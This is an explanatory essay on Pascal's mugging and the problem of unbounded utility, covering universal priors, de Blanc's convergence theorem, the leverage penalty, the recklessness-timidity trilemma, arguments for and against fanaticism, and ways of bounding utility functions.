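An agent might have a policy of ignoring all threats, so that nobody gains by making them. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this works against Yudkowsky's mugger but not against Bostrom's, who only offers a trade.

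Finite payoffs also avoid the usual objections to Pascal's wager. One is that infinite values lead to paradoxes and may make no sense. Bostrom's Pascal shares this doubt, and the mugger assures him that his own powers are finite. A second is that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief. If all the rewards are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel out.

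Finite payoffs for paying and refusing cancel only if their probabilities are almost equal. Suppose Pascal thinks some other being might reward him for keeping his wallet. His chance of 10^18 happy days is 10^(−16) if he pays and 1% lower if he refuses. The difference is 10^(−18), so paying gains him one happy day on average, which is what the wallet is worth to him. If the promised reward were a million times larger, a difference of one part in 100 million would be enough to offset the loss of the wallet. For the number in Yudkowsky's threat, any difference that a person could write down in decimals would determine whether he should pay.

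### Short descriptions of vast numbers

Yudkowsky's number uses a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3). To reach it, you take the value of one tower as the height of the next, and continue for about 3↑↑↑3 rounds.

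Writing out even 3↑↑↑3 in decimal would take far more material than the known universe contains. But a very short computer program could calculate it, given enough time and memory.

This matters because, on a common view, simpler hypotheses deserve more probability before we see any evidence. Ray Solomonoff made the idea precise in the 1960s by treating hypotheses as computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, and a hypothesis of complexity K gets a prior probability of roughly 2^(−K). A universal prior is a distribution of this kind, and it gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses two difficulties with Solomonoff's prior, neither of which blocks the mugging. The prior depends on a choice of universal Turing machine (in effect, a programming language),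 and no computer can calculate it exactly.

Suppose an extra arrow adds 8 bits to a program. Going from 3↑↑3 lives to 3↑↑↑3 then divides the probability by 256, while the payoff grows from under 8 trillion to a number with vastly more than trillions of digits. The next arrow again divides the probability by only 256. A full program for the Matrix story would be long, because it would have to specify the outer universe and the stranger's place in it. That makes the story very improbable, but the program's length is almost the same whether he threatens a hundred people or 3↑↑↑↑3.

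Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objected that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show this. He would readily assign a probability below 10^(−18) to a random stranger having such powers. Even an offer to save 10^100 lives might not be enough, because the mugger's story could easily take more than 332 bits to specify, and 2^(−332) is about 10^(−100). But if the offer is a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100), the story would need a complexity of more than 10^100 bits to offset it, which is absurd for something a person can explain in a minute. The payoff has to grow at least doubly exponentially to outweigh a complexity penalty. This is a fair criticism of the example as an argument about universal priors, although Bostrom's arithmetic still applies to anyone who accepts the probabilities that Pascal assigns in his example.

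The problem remains even if an agent refuses to talk to muggers, because expected utility sums over all computable hypotheses, and some of these will connect any action, such as raising your hand, to the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky notes that the same prior causes no trouble in ordinary prediction, where each hypothesis gives an observation a probability between 0 and 1, so complicated hypotheses can add very little to the total. Utilities have no such limits unless the utility function is bounded.

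### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem in 2006 with Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc proved that for a large class of agents the expected utility sum never has a finite value.

In each cycle of the model, an agent outputs an action and an environment returns a perception. An environment is a function from all the actions so far to the next perception. A policy is a function from the history of actions and perceptions to the next action. Together, a policy and an environment determine an infinite sequence of perceptions. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it evaluates a policy by averaging the utility of the resulting sequence over all environments, weighting each environment by its probability given what the agent has seen. Marcus Hutter's AIXI,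 a theoretical design for an ideal AI, chooses between policies this way.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- Every computable environment has a positive probability, and a computable function ρ gives a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's program. For example, the lower bound for program number i could be proportional to 2^(−i). The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
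- Utility depends only on the sequence of perceptions.
- Utility is "computably unbounded from above". This means that some program can examine the beginning of a sequence and, at least sometimes, certify that the utility will be at least m whatever follows. For every m, however large, at least one beginning that fits the agent's history must receive such a certificate.

De Blanc concludes that the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined. The proof has four steps.

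1. *A function that outgrows every computable function.* Number all computer programs and let B(n) be the largest output among the first n programs, ignoring any that never halt. For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. Suppose this were false for some f. Then for some constant c, f(n) + c would exceed B(n) for every n. By a standard result in computability theory, the recursion theorem, there is a program that outputs f(m) + c, where m is its own number. That program is one of the first m, so B(m) is at least f(m) + c, which is a contradiction.

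2. *Environments that yield that much utility.* For any m, a computer can find a beginning that guarantees a utility of at least m, by running the certifying program on all beginnings in parallel until one of them qualifies. Now let E(k) be the environment that runs program k, takes its output as m, finds such a beginning and feeds it to the agent one perception at a time, whatever the agent does. The search covers only beginnings that match the agent's history, so E(k) fits all the evidence.

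3. *Probability times utility.* Turning program k into a program for E(k) is a mechanical task. The function r(n), defined as the largest value of 1/ρ for the environments E(1) to E(n), is therefore computable, and by step 1, B(n) is at least r(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, let k be the program whose output is B(n). Then E(k) has a utility of at least B(n) and a prior probability of at least 1/r(n). The evidence cannot have made E(k) less probable, because E(k) predicts all of it with certainty. The product of probability and utility is therefore at least 1.

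4. *Infinitely many such terms.* B(n) grows without limit, so infinitely many different environments contribute at least 1 each, and the total cannot be finite.

The environments in the proof ignore the agent's actions, so they contribute equally to every policy's expected utility. If utility also has a lower bound, every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. De Blanc adds that if utility is computably unbounded from below, every expected utility is minus infinity or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, every one is undefined. An upper bound on utility is therefore not enough to make expected utilities finite. If utility is bounded above but not below, and the other assumptions hold, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity.

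### A proposed counterexample

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, had already proved a simpler version. The environment is a single function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tested finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, and its utility depends on the output. With the same kind of lower bound on probabilities, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

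*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, another LessWrong post, proposed an unbounded utility function with a finite expectation. The utility of an output n is n. The possible environments are f1, f2, f3 and so on, where the i-th has probability 3/4^i and never returns more than 2^i. The expected utility is at most the sum of 3/4^i × 2^i, which is 3.

Commenters replied that nobody can choose the list of environments, because it must contain every computable function that agrees with the observations so far. The author conceded after one reply described a missing function that agrees with f4 on every input the agent has tested but gives quite different values on all the others. Both functions fit the observations, so both belong on the list.

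De Blanc's theorem requires each program to have a guaranteed minimum probability, which must be computable before anyone knows whether the program describes an environment at all. In the exchange, one reader observed that the counterexample would work for an agent that could give zero probability to hypotheses with nothing in their favour except that no observation rules them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except October 21, 2011. Another suggested dividing each hypothesis's probability by its utility. The theorem does not cover such a prior, which has no computable lower bound of the required kind because finding the utility means running the program, which may never halt. A third commenter thought this made de Blanc's result easy to oversell.

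De Blanc lists four ways to avoid his conclusion. One is to let an agent's utility depend on something other than its perceptions. His proof would then no longer apply, though he thinks a similar argument might. The paper assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, which he calls perhaps its most philosophically questionable assumption. He compares it to a person who cares only about perceiving family and friends and not about the people themselves. Some readers think dropping this assumption makes little difference, since perceptions are an agent's only evidence about outcomes. The agent could then assign each sequence of perceptions the average utility of the outcomes it might indicate. But this assumes that the average exists.

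Utility could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is an agent whose utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of its perceptions, which is unbounded but has a finite expectation. Program i takes only about log2(i) bits to specify, so if its weight is 2^(−i), the utilities rise far more slowly than the probabilities fall. However, it is hard to imagine wanting this. The remaining options are to consider fewer hypotheses or to bound the utility function. De Blanc thinks bounding it may be the simplest approach, since this guarantees that expected utility converges.

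### Making probability fall as the payoff rises

Many people first reply to the mugger that larger promises are less believable. Baumann (2009) makes this reply to Bostrom in *Counting on numbers*. Pascal also makes it early in Bostrom's dialogue, when he says that he would trust an offer of 20,000 livres much less than an offer of 100, and the mugger does not object. On this account, Pascal's mistake is to name one probability for any promise the mugger might make before he has heard the promise.

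If a promise of N happy days has probability p(N) of being kept, its expected payoff is p(N) × N days. The table compares three rates at which p(N) might fall as N grows.

| p(N) | N = 10^6 | N = 10^12 | N = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1,000 × √N) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/(1,000 × N) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1/(1,000 × N^2) | 10^(−9) | 10^(−15) | 10^(−21) |

In the first row the probability falls more slowly than the payoff rises, so the mugger can always succeed by promising more. In the second it falls at the same rate, so raising the offer makes no difference. In the third it falls faster, so larger offers are worth less.

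*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, argues for the second row over the third. Suppose the mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times, promising a small reward each time, instead of asking for $20 once and promising a large one. An agent whose probabilities fall faster than payoffs rise might accept all the small offers and reject the large one, although the totals are the same. This objection is weak because a stranger who promises a small reward may well be more likely to deliver it, in which case the two arrangements are not equivalent.

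A probability that shrinks fast enough to offset the payoff of any one offer may still not be enough when there are many offers. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise n days with probability 1/2^n. The expected value of the offer is then less than a hundred-millionth of a day, so he keeps his wallet.

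The mugger replies that his boss has arranged for 2^n colleagues to make the same promise silently. The factor 2^n cancels the 1/2^n, leaving the sum of n/(10^6 × (n + 1,000)). The terms approach one millionth instead of zero, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal thinks the story about the boss has one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but dividing an infinite sum by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite. Pascal can make the sum converge again by using a probability that falls exponentially in x. The mugger then asks what reason Pascal has for the new formula, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal has none.

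Hiller and Hasan's own solution is a version of the many-gods objection. The mugger draws attention to fantastic rewards for paying, but Pascal has equally good reason to expect fantastic rewards for refusing. Each improbable reward on one side has a counterpart on the other, so they cancel out. They add that the mugger's behaviour is evidence against his story, since a being with such powers would have little need for Pascal's money.

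Yudkowsky rejects this kind of cancellation. Even if the prior probabilities of saving and killing 3↑↑↑3 people matched, hearing the mugger promise to save them would not be exactly as likely under both hypotheses, and even the smallest difference would decide the result. Cancellation also has the same problem as the Pasadena game. If both sets of rewards have infinite expected utility, pairing their members differently gives different answers, and Hiller and Hasan need a reason to prefer the pairing in which everything balances.

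### The leverage penalty

Lowering the probability of any event because it affects many people would be a poor rule. As Yudkowsky notes, the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and could not assume it was very unlikely just because so many people would die. He also considered penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but an agent that applied this penalty should suspect that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because simulating those would take much less computation.

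The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more principled version in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Large disasters may be as likely as they seem, but few people can be in a position to cause or prevent them. Suppose a world contains N people, and one of them controls everyone's fate. Before you know anything about your position, your chance of being that person is 1/N, so the expected number of people whose fate you control is N × 1/N = 1, however large N is. Yudkowsky calls this the leverage penalty.

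The leverage penalty works only if it makes the probability of controlling N lives fall at least as fast as 1/N. If the probability fell more slowly, the expected number of lives would grow with N, and hypotheses about ever larger worlds would dominate every decision. But a penalty of 1/N is not enough by itself, because the hypotheses that you can save N lives, N + 1 lives, N + 2 lives and so on would each contribute one expected life, and together they would contribute infinitely many. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. A hypothesis of complexity K in which you can save N lives gets a probability of about 2^(−K)/N, so it contributes about 2^(−K) expected lives. These contributions have a finite sum if the hypotheses are suitably encoded as programs.

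Critics worry that the penalty rules out too much. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an agent who accepts it should start by assigning perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity can do anything about global warming, because so many future people would benefit. But about 40 bits of evidence are enough to overcome a probability that low. In Yudkowsky's more extreme example, humanity's future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, and the prior probability of being among the 100 billion or so humans who determine whether it happens is about 10^(−68). Overcoming that takes about 226 bits. The eyes send the brain around a megabit per second, so looking around a room is enough to establish that you are an early inhabitant of Earth, and the penalty does little harm at this scale.

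With larger payoffs, the prior can be too low for any evidence to overcome. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and when you refuse, he opens a fiery gap in the sky. The prior probability that his offer is real is one in a googolplex, or 1 in 10^(10^100). Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could favour one hypothesis over another by at most 10^(10^26) to 1. It will therefore always remain more likely that your neurons have rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination.

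An agent with this prior may still act sensibly. Suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Seeing it raises the probability that the mugger is honest from 1/N to 10^9/N, so paying would save a billion lives on average. The agent pays whatever the value of N, so its decision depends only on the strength of the evidence, which seems right. But Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that the agent pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying.

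If the sky opened, Yudkowsky would prefer to conclude that his original probability was a mistake. The mugger can reply that if you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the sky open, and you would then give his story one chance in a thousand, consistency requires you to give it at least one chance in a trillion now. That is far more than 1/N, so you should pay before seeing anything. Yudkowsky accepts that his position is incoherent and defends it on the grounds that no reasoner has unlimited computing power. That defense is hard to accept here, because the calculation takes one line and the mugger has already done it.

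The penalty can also determine which physical theories an agent accepts. Yudkowsky imagines a colleague who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Humanity would then control the fate of that many people, so an agent with a leverage penalty must reject the equations, however well they fit. The penalty would not block a theory that allowed a smaller future, even if the evidence for it were much weaker.

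If the universe contains infinitely many people, everyone could be in a position to affect N others, so it is unclear what the penalty should be. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a theory of rational choice should not depend in this way on what cosmologists currently believe. An alternative to counting people is to weight them by how easy they are to locate. In the discussion of the original mugging, Wei Dai proposed giving more weight to the welfare of people whose universe and place within it could be specified by a shorter program. The weights of everyone in a universe then add up to no more than its prior probability. Yudkowsky objected that, under this scheme, building a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him would make his life more valuable. A later LessWrong post, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, raises the possibility of an infinite universe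 that is the same everywhere. No finite description could single out any place in it, so there might be no natural way to give its inhabitants weights with a finite total.

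## The choice between recklessness, timidity and intransitive preferences

A leverage penalty deals with the mugger by lowering the probability that he will keep his word. That doesn't help when the chances are known. An agent must then decide how much probability to give up for a larger payoff, and Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every way of deciding has an unattractive consequence. Beckstead developed the argument in a 2013 dissertation, and he and Thomas published the full version in the journal *Noûs* ten years later.

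### Devil at Your Deathbed

You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
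|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 1/2 |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.007 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1.9 × 10^(−22) |

After 50,000 trades, your chance of surviving the night is below one in 10^21, and you die. Each trade seemed well worth making, since it offered ten times as much life for a 0.1% fall in probability. But together the trades replaced a guaranteed year of life with almost certain death. You could have stopped after ten trades, with a 99% chance of living 10 billion years, but the eleventh trade was on the same terms as the tenth, so it seemed just as worthwhile.

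### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking prospects has at least one of three properties, regardless of the numbers or the good involved. In the definitions, getting a payoff "with probability p" means getting it with probability p and getting nothing otherwise.

- Recklessness: take any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however small. Some finite payoff y is so large that getting it with probability p is better than a guaranteed x.
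- Timidity: by any standard of closeness, there are a finite payoff x and two close-together positive probabilities, p and a slightly smaller q, such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting y with probability q, for every finite payoff y.
- Non-transitivity: there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

A standard of closeness determines which falls in probability count as slight. If a 0.1% fall counts as slight, a timid view of length of life implies that, for some x and p, a chance p of x years is no worse than a 0.1% smaller chance of any number of years. A timid view must have an implication like this under every standard, however strict.

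If a view is not timid, then by some standard of closeness, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability. We can start with x for sure and make such trades until the probability is down to p. Each prospect is better than the one before, so if betterness is transitive, the last is better than the first. Since this works for any x and p, the view is reckless.

The argument requires that finitely many slight falls can bring the probability down to p. With falls of 0.1%, about 6,900 trades are enough to reach one in a thousand. The argument could fail if slight falls had to become ever smaller near 1/2, so that the series approached 1/2 but never passed it. Beckstead and Thomas rule this out by requiring that the numbers close to any probability include an interval around it. Once the probability is inside that interval around 1/2, one trade can bring it to exactly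 1/2, and the next can take it lower.

The philosopher Larry Temkin is the most prominent defender of giving up transitivity. Doing so lets you accept every trade and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. But if you prefer the first, you would pay the devil a fee to have it back, and could then start the series again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think their objections to recklessness and timidity could reasonably make someone more confident in doing so.

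### Why timidity amounts to a bound

For an agent who maximizes expected utility, choosing between recklessness and timidity means choosing between an unbounded and a bounded utility function. If the baseline has utility 0, a chance p of payoff y has expected utility p · u(y).

A chance p of y is better than x for sure if and only if u(y) is greater than u(x)/p. If utility has no upper bound, then for any x and p, some y meets this condition, so the agent is reckless. If utility never exceeds U, then for any x with positive utility and any p smaller than u(x)/U, p · u(y) is less than u(x) for every y, so the agent is not reckless.

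*Timidity.* If utility has no upper bound, then for any x, p and q there is a y with q · u(y) greater than p · u(x), so the agent is not timid. If utility is bounded above, let U be its least upper bound. By any standard of closeness, some q below 1 counts as close to 1. Since q · U is less than U, some payoff x has a utility of at least q · U. Any payoff with probability q has an expected utility of at most q · U, so x for sure is at least as good, and the agent is timid.

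The agent with utility x/(x + 10) accepts the devil's first four trades and then holds a ticket for 10,000 years with probability 0.996, which has an expected utility of 0.995011. The fifth ticket works with probability 0.995010. Since this agent's utility is always below 1, the fifth ticket has a lower expected utility than the fourth, however many years it offers. The agent with utility log(1 + x) stops too, after about 1,000 trades, because by then another factor of 10 adds too little utility to offset the lower probability. But the devil can persuade this agent to continue by squaring the number of years at each trade, which roughly doubles the utility. The logarithmic agent is therefore reckless, although it declines some of the original offers.

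The same proofs apply to losses. An agent whose utility has no lower bound would choose 1,000 years of certain suffering over a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some much longer period.

An agent who follows Buchak's theory of risk still faces this choice. The theory weights an outcome by r(chance of doing at least that well) minus r(chance of doing better), where the risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, so even a very unlikely outcome has some positive weight. If r(p) is p^2, a one-in-a-million chance of the best outcome has a weight of one in a trillion. To prefer the gamble, the agent then needs a payoff with more than a trillion times the utility of the sure alternative, while an ordinary expected utility maximizer needs more than a million times. If utility is unbounded, there is always such a payoff, so the cautious agent is still reckless. The agent could avoid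 recklessness without bounding utility only if r were zero, or infinitesimally small, for some positive probabilities, which would be a form of probability discounting.

### What follows from recklessness alone

Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view, including those that reject expected utility theory, faces one of the paradoxes of the St Petersburg gamble. Recklessness implies that, for any starting payoff x0, there is a payoff x1 such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x0 for sure, a payoff x2 such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x1 for sure, and so on. For someone who values lives equally, the first five payoffs could be 1, 3, 13, 105 and 1,681 lives. A generalized St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2^n chance of xn for each n from 1 upward.

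For each n, this gamble turns out at least as well in every state as a 1/2^n chance of xn alone, which is better than getting x(n−1) for sure. By statewise dominance and transitivity, the gamble is therefore better than every prize it can yield. A reckless view must give up either statewise dominance or prospect-outcome dominance, whatever its theory of risk.

Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs. It implies that for any positive probability p and any finite number of years x, there is a finite number of years y such that a chance p of living happily for y years is better than living happily for x years for sure. Living happily forever is better than living happily for y years, so a chance p of living happily forever is also better than x years for sure. A reckless agent would therefore settle for a finite payoff only if certain that an infinite one was impossible.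 When all the payoffs are finite, the size of the chance still matters to the agent.

A slightly stronger assumption makes the obsession worse. Suppose one option is better than another if it is at least as good when some proposition is true and better when it is false. Now let A give an infinite payoff with probability p and nothing otherwise, and let B give it with a smaller probability q and a finite payoff otherwise. We can arrange the two so that A yields the infinite payoff whenever B does, and in those cases they tie. In the remaining cases, A has some chance of the infinite payoff and B has none, so A is better. Any increase in the chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is then worth more than any finite payoff.

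An obsession with infinite payoffs might change little about what people should do if, as Bostrom has suggested, whatever best helps our descendants to flourish also gives them the best chance of reaching an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas reply that the reasons would still be strange. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live until someone discovered how to give you infinite value, and the suffering that lung cancer causes would hardly count. They also imagine a civilization at the limits of technology that must divide its resources between building an excellent but finite utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its members were obsessed with infinite payoffs, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they became increasingly certain that it was hopeless.

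Someone who rejects recklessness may still be committed to acting recklessly. Suppose you are unsure which theory of value is right, and each candidate ranks prospects by the expectation of its own utility function. You maximize expected utility, and you prefer A to B whenever every candidate ranks A at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. By Harsanyi's theorem, your utility function is then a sum of the candidates' functions, each with a positive weight. Unless the other theories count the good in question as bad enough to cancel it, the sum is unbounded above if any one of these functions is, so even slight confidence in one reckless theory makes you reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could be an objection to this way of handling moral uncertainty, and that a person could instead follow the theory they find most probable.

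### Wilkinson's case for recklessness

Most defenders of recklessness accept it because expected value theory implies it. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues for it from weaker premises. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who is choosing between two charities. One would spend the money on bednets and certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, that the research would lead to infinitely many blissful lives with this donation but not without it. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better.

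He gives little weight to how absurd this sounds, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a good reason for caution, but it also applies to the devil's trades. If people cannot picture 10^50,000 years or a chance of one in 10^21, we should be suspicious of their feeling that every trade is attractive.

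Wilkinson's trade-off argument has two premises. The first is that betterness is transitive. The second, Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some fixed ratio r below 1, perhaps 0.999999, such that a large enough increase in any payoff makes up for multiplying its probability by r. Repeated trades then lead to recklessness, as they did with the devil. Wilkinson admits that rejecting Minimal Trade-Offs has no obvious drawback except that it is counterintuitive. An agent with a bounded utility function rejects it, so this argument will not persuade anyone who already finds a bound more plausible than recklessness.

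According to another of his premises, Scale Independence, if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Anyone who denies recklessness must hold that for some probability p and some value v, no payoff with probability p, however large, is better than getting v for certain.

- A chance p of some large payoff is better than some smaller sure value. Multiplying everything until the smaller value equals v then reverses the ranking, which violates Scale Independence.
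- A chance p of any payoff, however large, fails to beat even the smallest sure value. Then, somewhere between p and 1, there are two probabilities as close together as you like such that no payoff with the lower one is better than any positive payoff with the higher one.

Wilkinson finds both absurd. Bounded utility leads to the first. With utility n/(n + 1,000) for n lives saved, a 90% chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain, but saving a million for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two million. He thinks such a reversal would be reasonable for dollars or apples, which can be worth less the more one has, but not for moral value itself. But for an expected utility maximizer, Scale Independence allows only utility functions proportional to a fixed power of the payoff, such as the payoff itself or its square root. These are all unbounded, so the premise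 excludes bounded utility from the start.

His remaining arguments concern things the agent cannot affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simple version, due to Russell, which the following numbers illustrate. You can create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. Whichever you choose, a distant planet will be empty if the gamble would succeed. If the gamble would fail, the planet will have between 1 and 10 happy inhabitants, with a 9% chance of each number. The total number of lives is then distributed as follows.

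| Total number of lives | Probability if you choose the sure life | Probability if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 to 10 (each) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Gambling moves 1% of the probability from the worst total to the best, so it is better by stochastic dominance. If the distant planet should make no difference to your choice, the gamble must also be better on its own. The same argument applies to a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives and to every smaller chance, so it leads to recklessness.

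In this example the planet's population depends on whether the gamble would succeed. Wilkinson's Indology argument, named after the study of India's history, does not rely on such a connection. Suppose you are uncertain how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley, over a wide enough range in both directions. Then for some gamble that you consider no better than a sure payoff, the gamble plus the valley's history stochastically dominates the sure payoff plus the same history, so you must prefer the gamble. But suppose you could find out exactly how good that history was. By a principle Wilkinson calls Background Independence, adding a known, fixed amount of value to both options cannot change their ranking, so whatever you learned, you would conclude that the gamble was no better than the sure payoff. You know this in advance, yet you must prefer the gamble until you have finished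 the research.

### Russell's reply

Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied that the general principles behind these arguments conflict with one another when prospects have infinitely many outcomes. One of these principles is Separability: an uncertain background you cannot affect never changes which option is better. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, gives an example of the conflict. Let H be a St Petersburg gamble that you play only if a certain coin lands heads, and let T be one that you play only if it lands tails. They are equally good. Now suppose someone in a distant galaxy also plays H, with the same coin and the same prizes.

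| Combined payoff | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if you choose H | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Probability if you choose T | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The table continues in the same way for larger payoffs. Choosing T replaces a 1/2 chance of nothing with a 1/2 chance of 2, so T is better by stochastic dominance. Separability, however, implies that the two options are still equally good.

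The Indology argument has a similar problem. It relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection, which says that if X is not better than Y given any possible answer to some question, then X is not better than Y. Suppose that X and Y, like Lin's tickets, are independent generalized St Petersburg gambles, and that X's prizes are one step further along the sequence than Y's. X is better by stochastic dominance, but every prize X could yield is worse than Y, which violates Negative Reflection. Since recklessness implies that such gambles exist, stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that recklessness is false, so an argument that uses both to prove recklessness must have a false premise.

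Restricting the principles to finite cases removes the contradiction and restores the conclusion. The argument about the distant planet needs Separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes, to which Russell's counterexample does not apply. He also proves that the finite Sure-Thing Principle, Background Independence and a few further assumptions imply recklessness about gains or about losses. But he asks what could justify the restricted principles without also justifying the general ones. If distant events sometimes matter to a choice, the intuition that they never do is weaker evidence that they don't matter in any particular case. Wilkinson concedes that the argument from unrestricted Separability is unsound but maintains that a more careful version can be defended.

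Bounded utility lets an agent keep stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection without restriction. Russell describes two forms. In the first, the agent adds one bounded function for nearby events to another for distant ones. This agent also keeps Separability, and avoids the argument about the distant planet because the total number of lives no longer determines how good an outcome is, so 11 lives here may be worth less than 1 here and 10 there. But improvements in one region cannot always compensate for losses in another. In the second, the agent applies a single bounded function to the total. This allows such compensation, but even known and unalterable facts about the past can then affect which option is better. Russell finds all the consistent views strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them.

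Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against recklessness, taken in full generality, conflict with three plausible principles: that preferences never run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle, and that any outcome could be better or worse. A bounded utility function can satisfy all three, so it must violate those intuitions in some cases. Tarsney suggests a position between accepting and rejecting recklessness, in which people who find recklessness counterintuitive should have incomplete preferences and rank neither the long shot nor the sure payoff above the other. Such an agent need not give Pascal's mugger their wallet, but would not object to someone else doing so.

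## Ways to bound a utility function and how to set the bound

An agent who finds recklessness worse than timidity still has to choose a particular bounded function. Functions with the same ceiling can lead to different choices about payoffs near it. For tiny probabilities of vast payoffs, the choice depends on the ratio of a small loss to the distance to the ceiling, and hardly at all on the shape of the curve. The agent can use this ratio to decide which offers to refuse.

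### Caps and asymptotes

The simplest construction is a hard cap. Utility rises in proportion to the payoff up to some amount k and then stays constant:

u(x) = min(x, k)/k.

Cramér put a hard cap on the utility of money. According to *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he argued that ten million coins would already satisfy every reasonable desire. An agent with a hard cap at k is indifferent between k and anything larger, even when it could have the larger payoff without giving anything up. The functions x/(x + k) and 1 − e^(−x/k) avoid this because they keep rising toward their ceiling without reaching it. An agent with either function ranks sure payoffs as an agent with unbounded utility would.

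On a computer, a utility function that should only approach its bound can reach it. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so once x exceeds about 37 times k, they round 1 − e^(−x/k) to exactly 1, and all larger payoffs get the same utility. A program can postpone the problem by storing the shortfall from 1, e^(−x/k), instead.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a cruder rule, which multiplies probability by value but counts any offer above a certain value as worth nothing. In its example, the limit is 20 billion and the mugger asks for 20. A promise of 100 quadrillion counts as zero, so the agent keeps its money. But if the agent gives the mugger a one in 100 million chance of delivering, a promise of 20 billion is worth 200 and a promise of 20 billion and one is worth nothing, so the agent accepts the worse offer and rejects the better one. A true cap avoids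 this problem because a larger promise never counts for less than a smaller one. It would count 100 quadrillion as 20 billion, which is worth 0.00002 at the essay's probability of one in a quadrillion, so the agent would still refuse.

The two asymptotic functions differ most for an agent who already has a great deal. Suppose the agent is sure of 20k and can stake all of it on a gamble for something larger. With 1 − e^(−x/k), the sure payoff has a utility within e^(−20) of the maximum, so the agent refuses any gamble with more than about a 2 in a billion chance of losing. With x/(x + k), the sure payoff has a utility of 20/21, so the agent will accept almost a 1 in 21 chance of losing if the prize is large enough.

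### Bounds on both sides

A utility function needs both an upper and a lower bound, because otherwise someone could exploit the agent by promising huge gains or threatening huge losses. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, proposed several functions with both bounds that are easy to calculate with.

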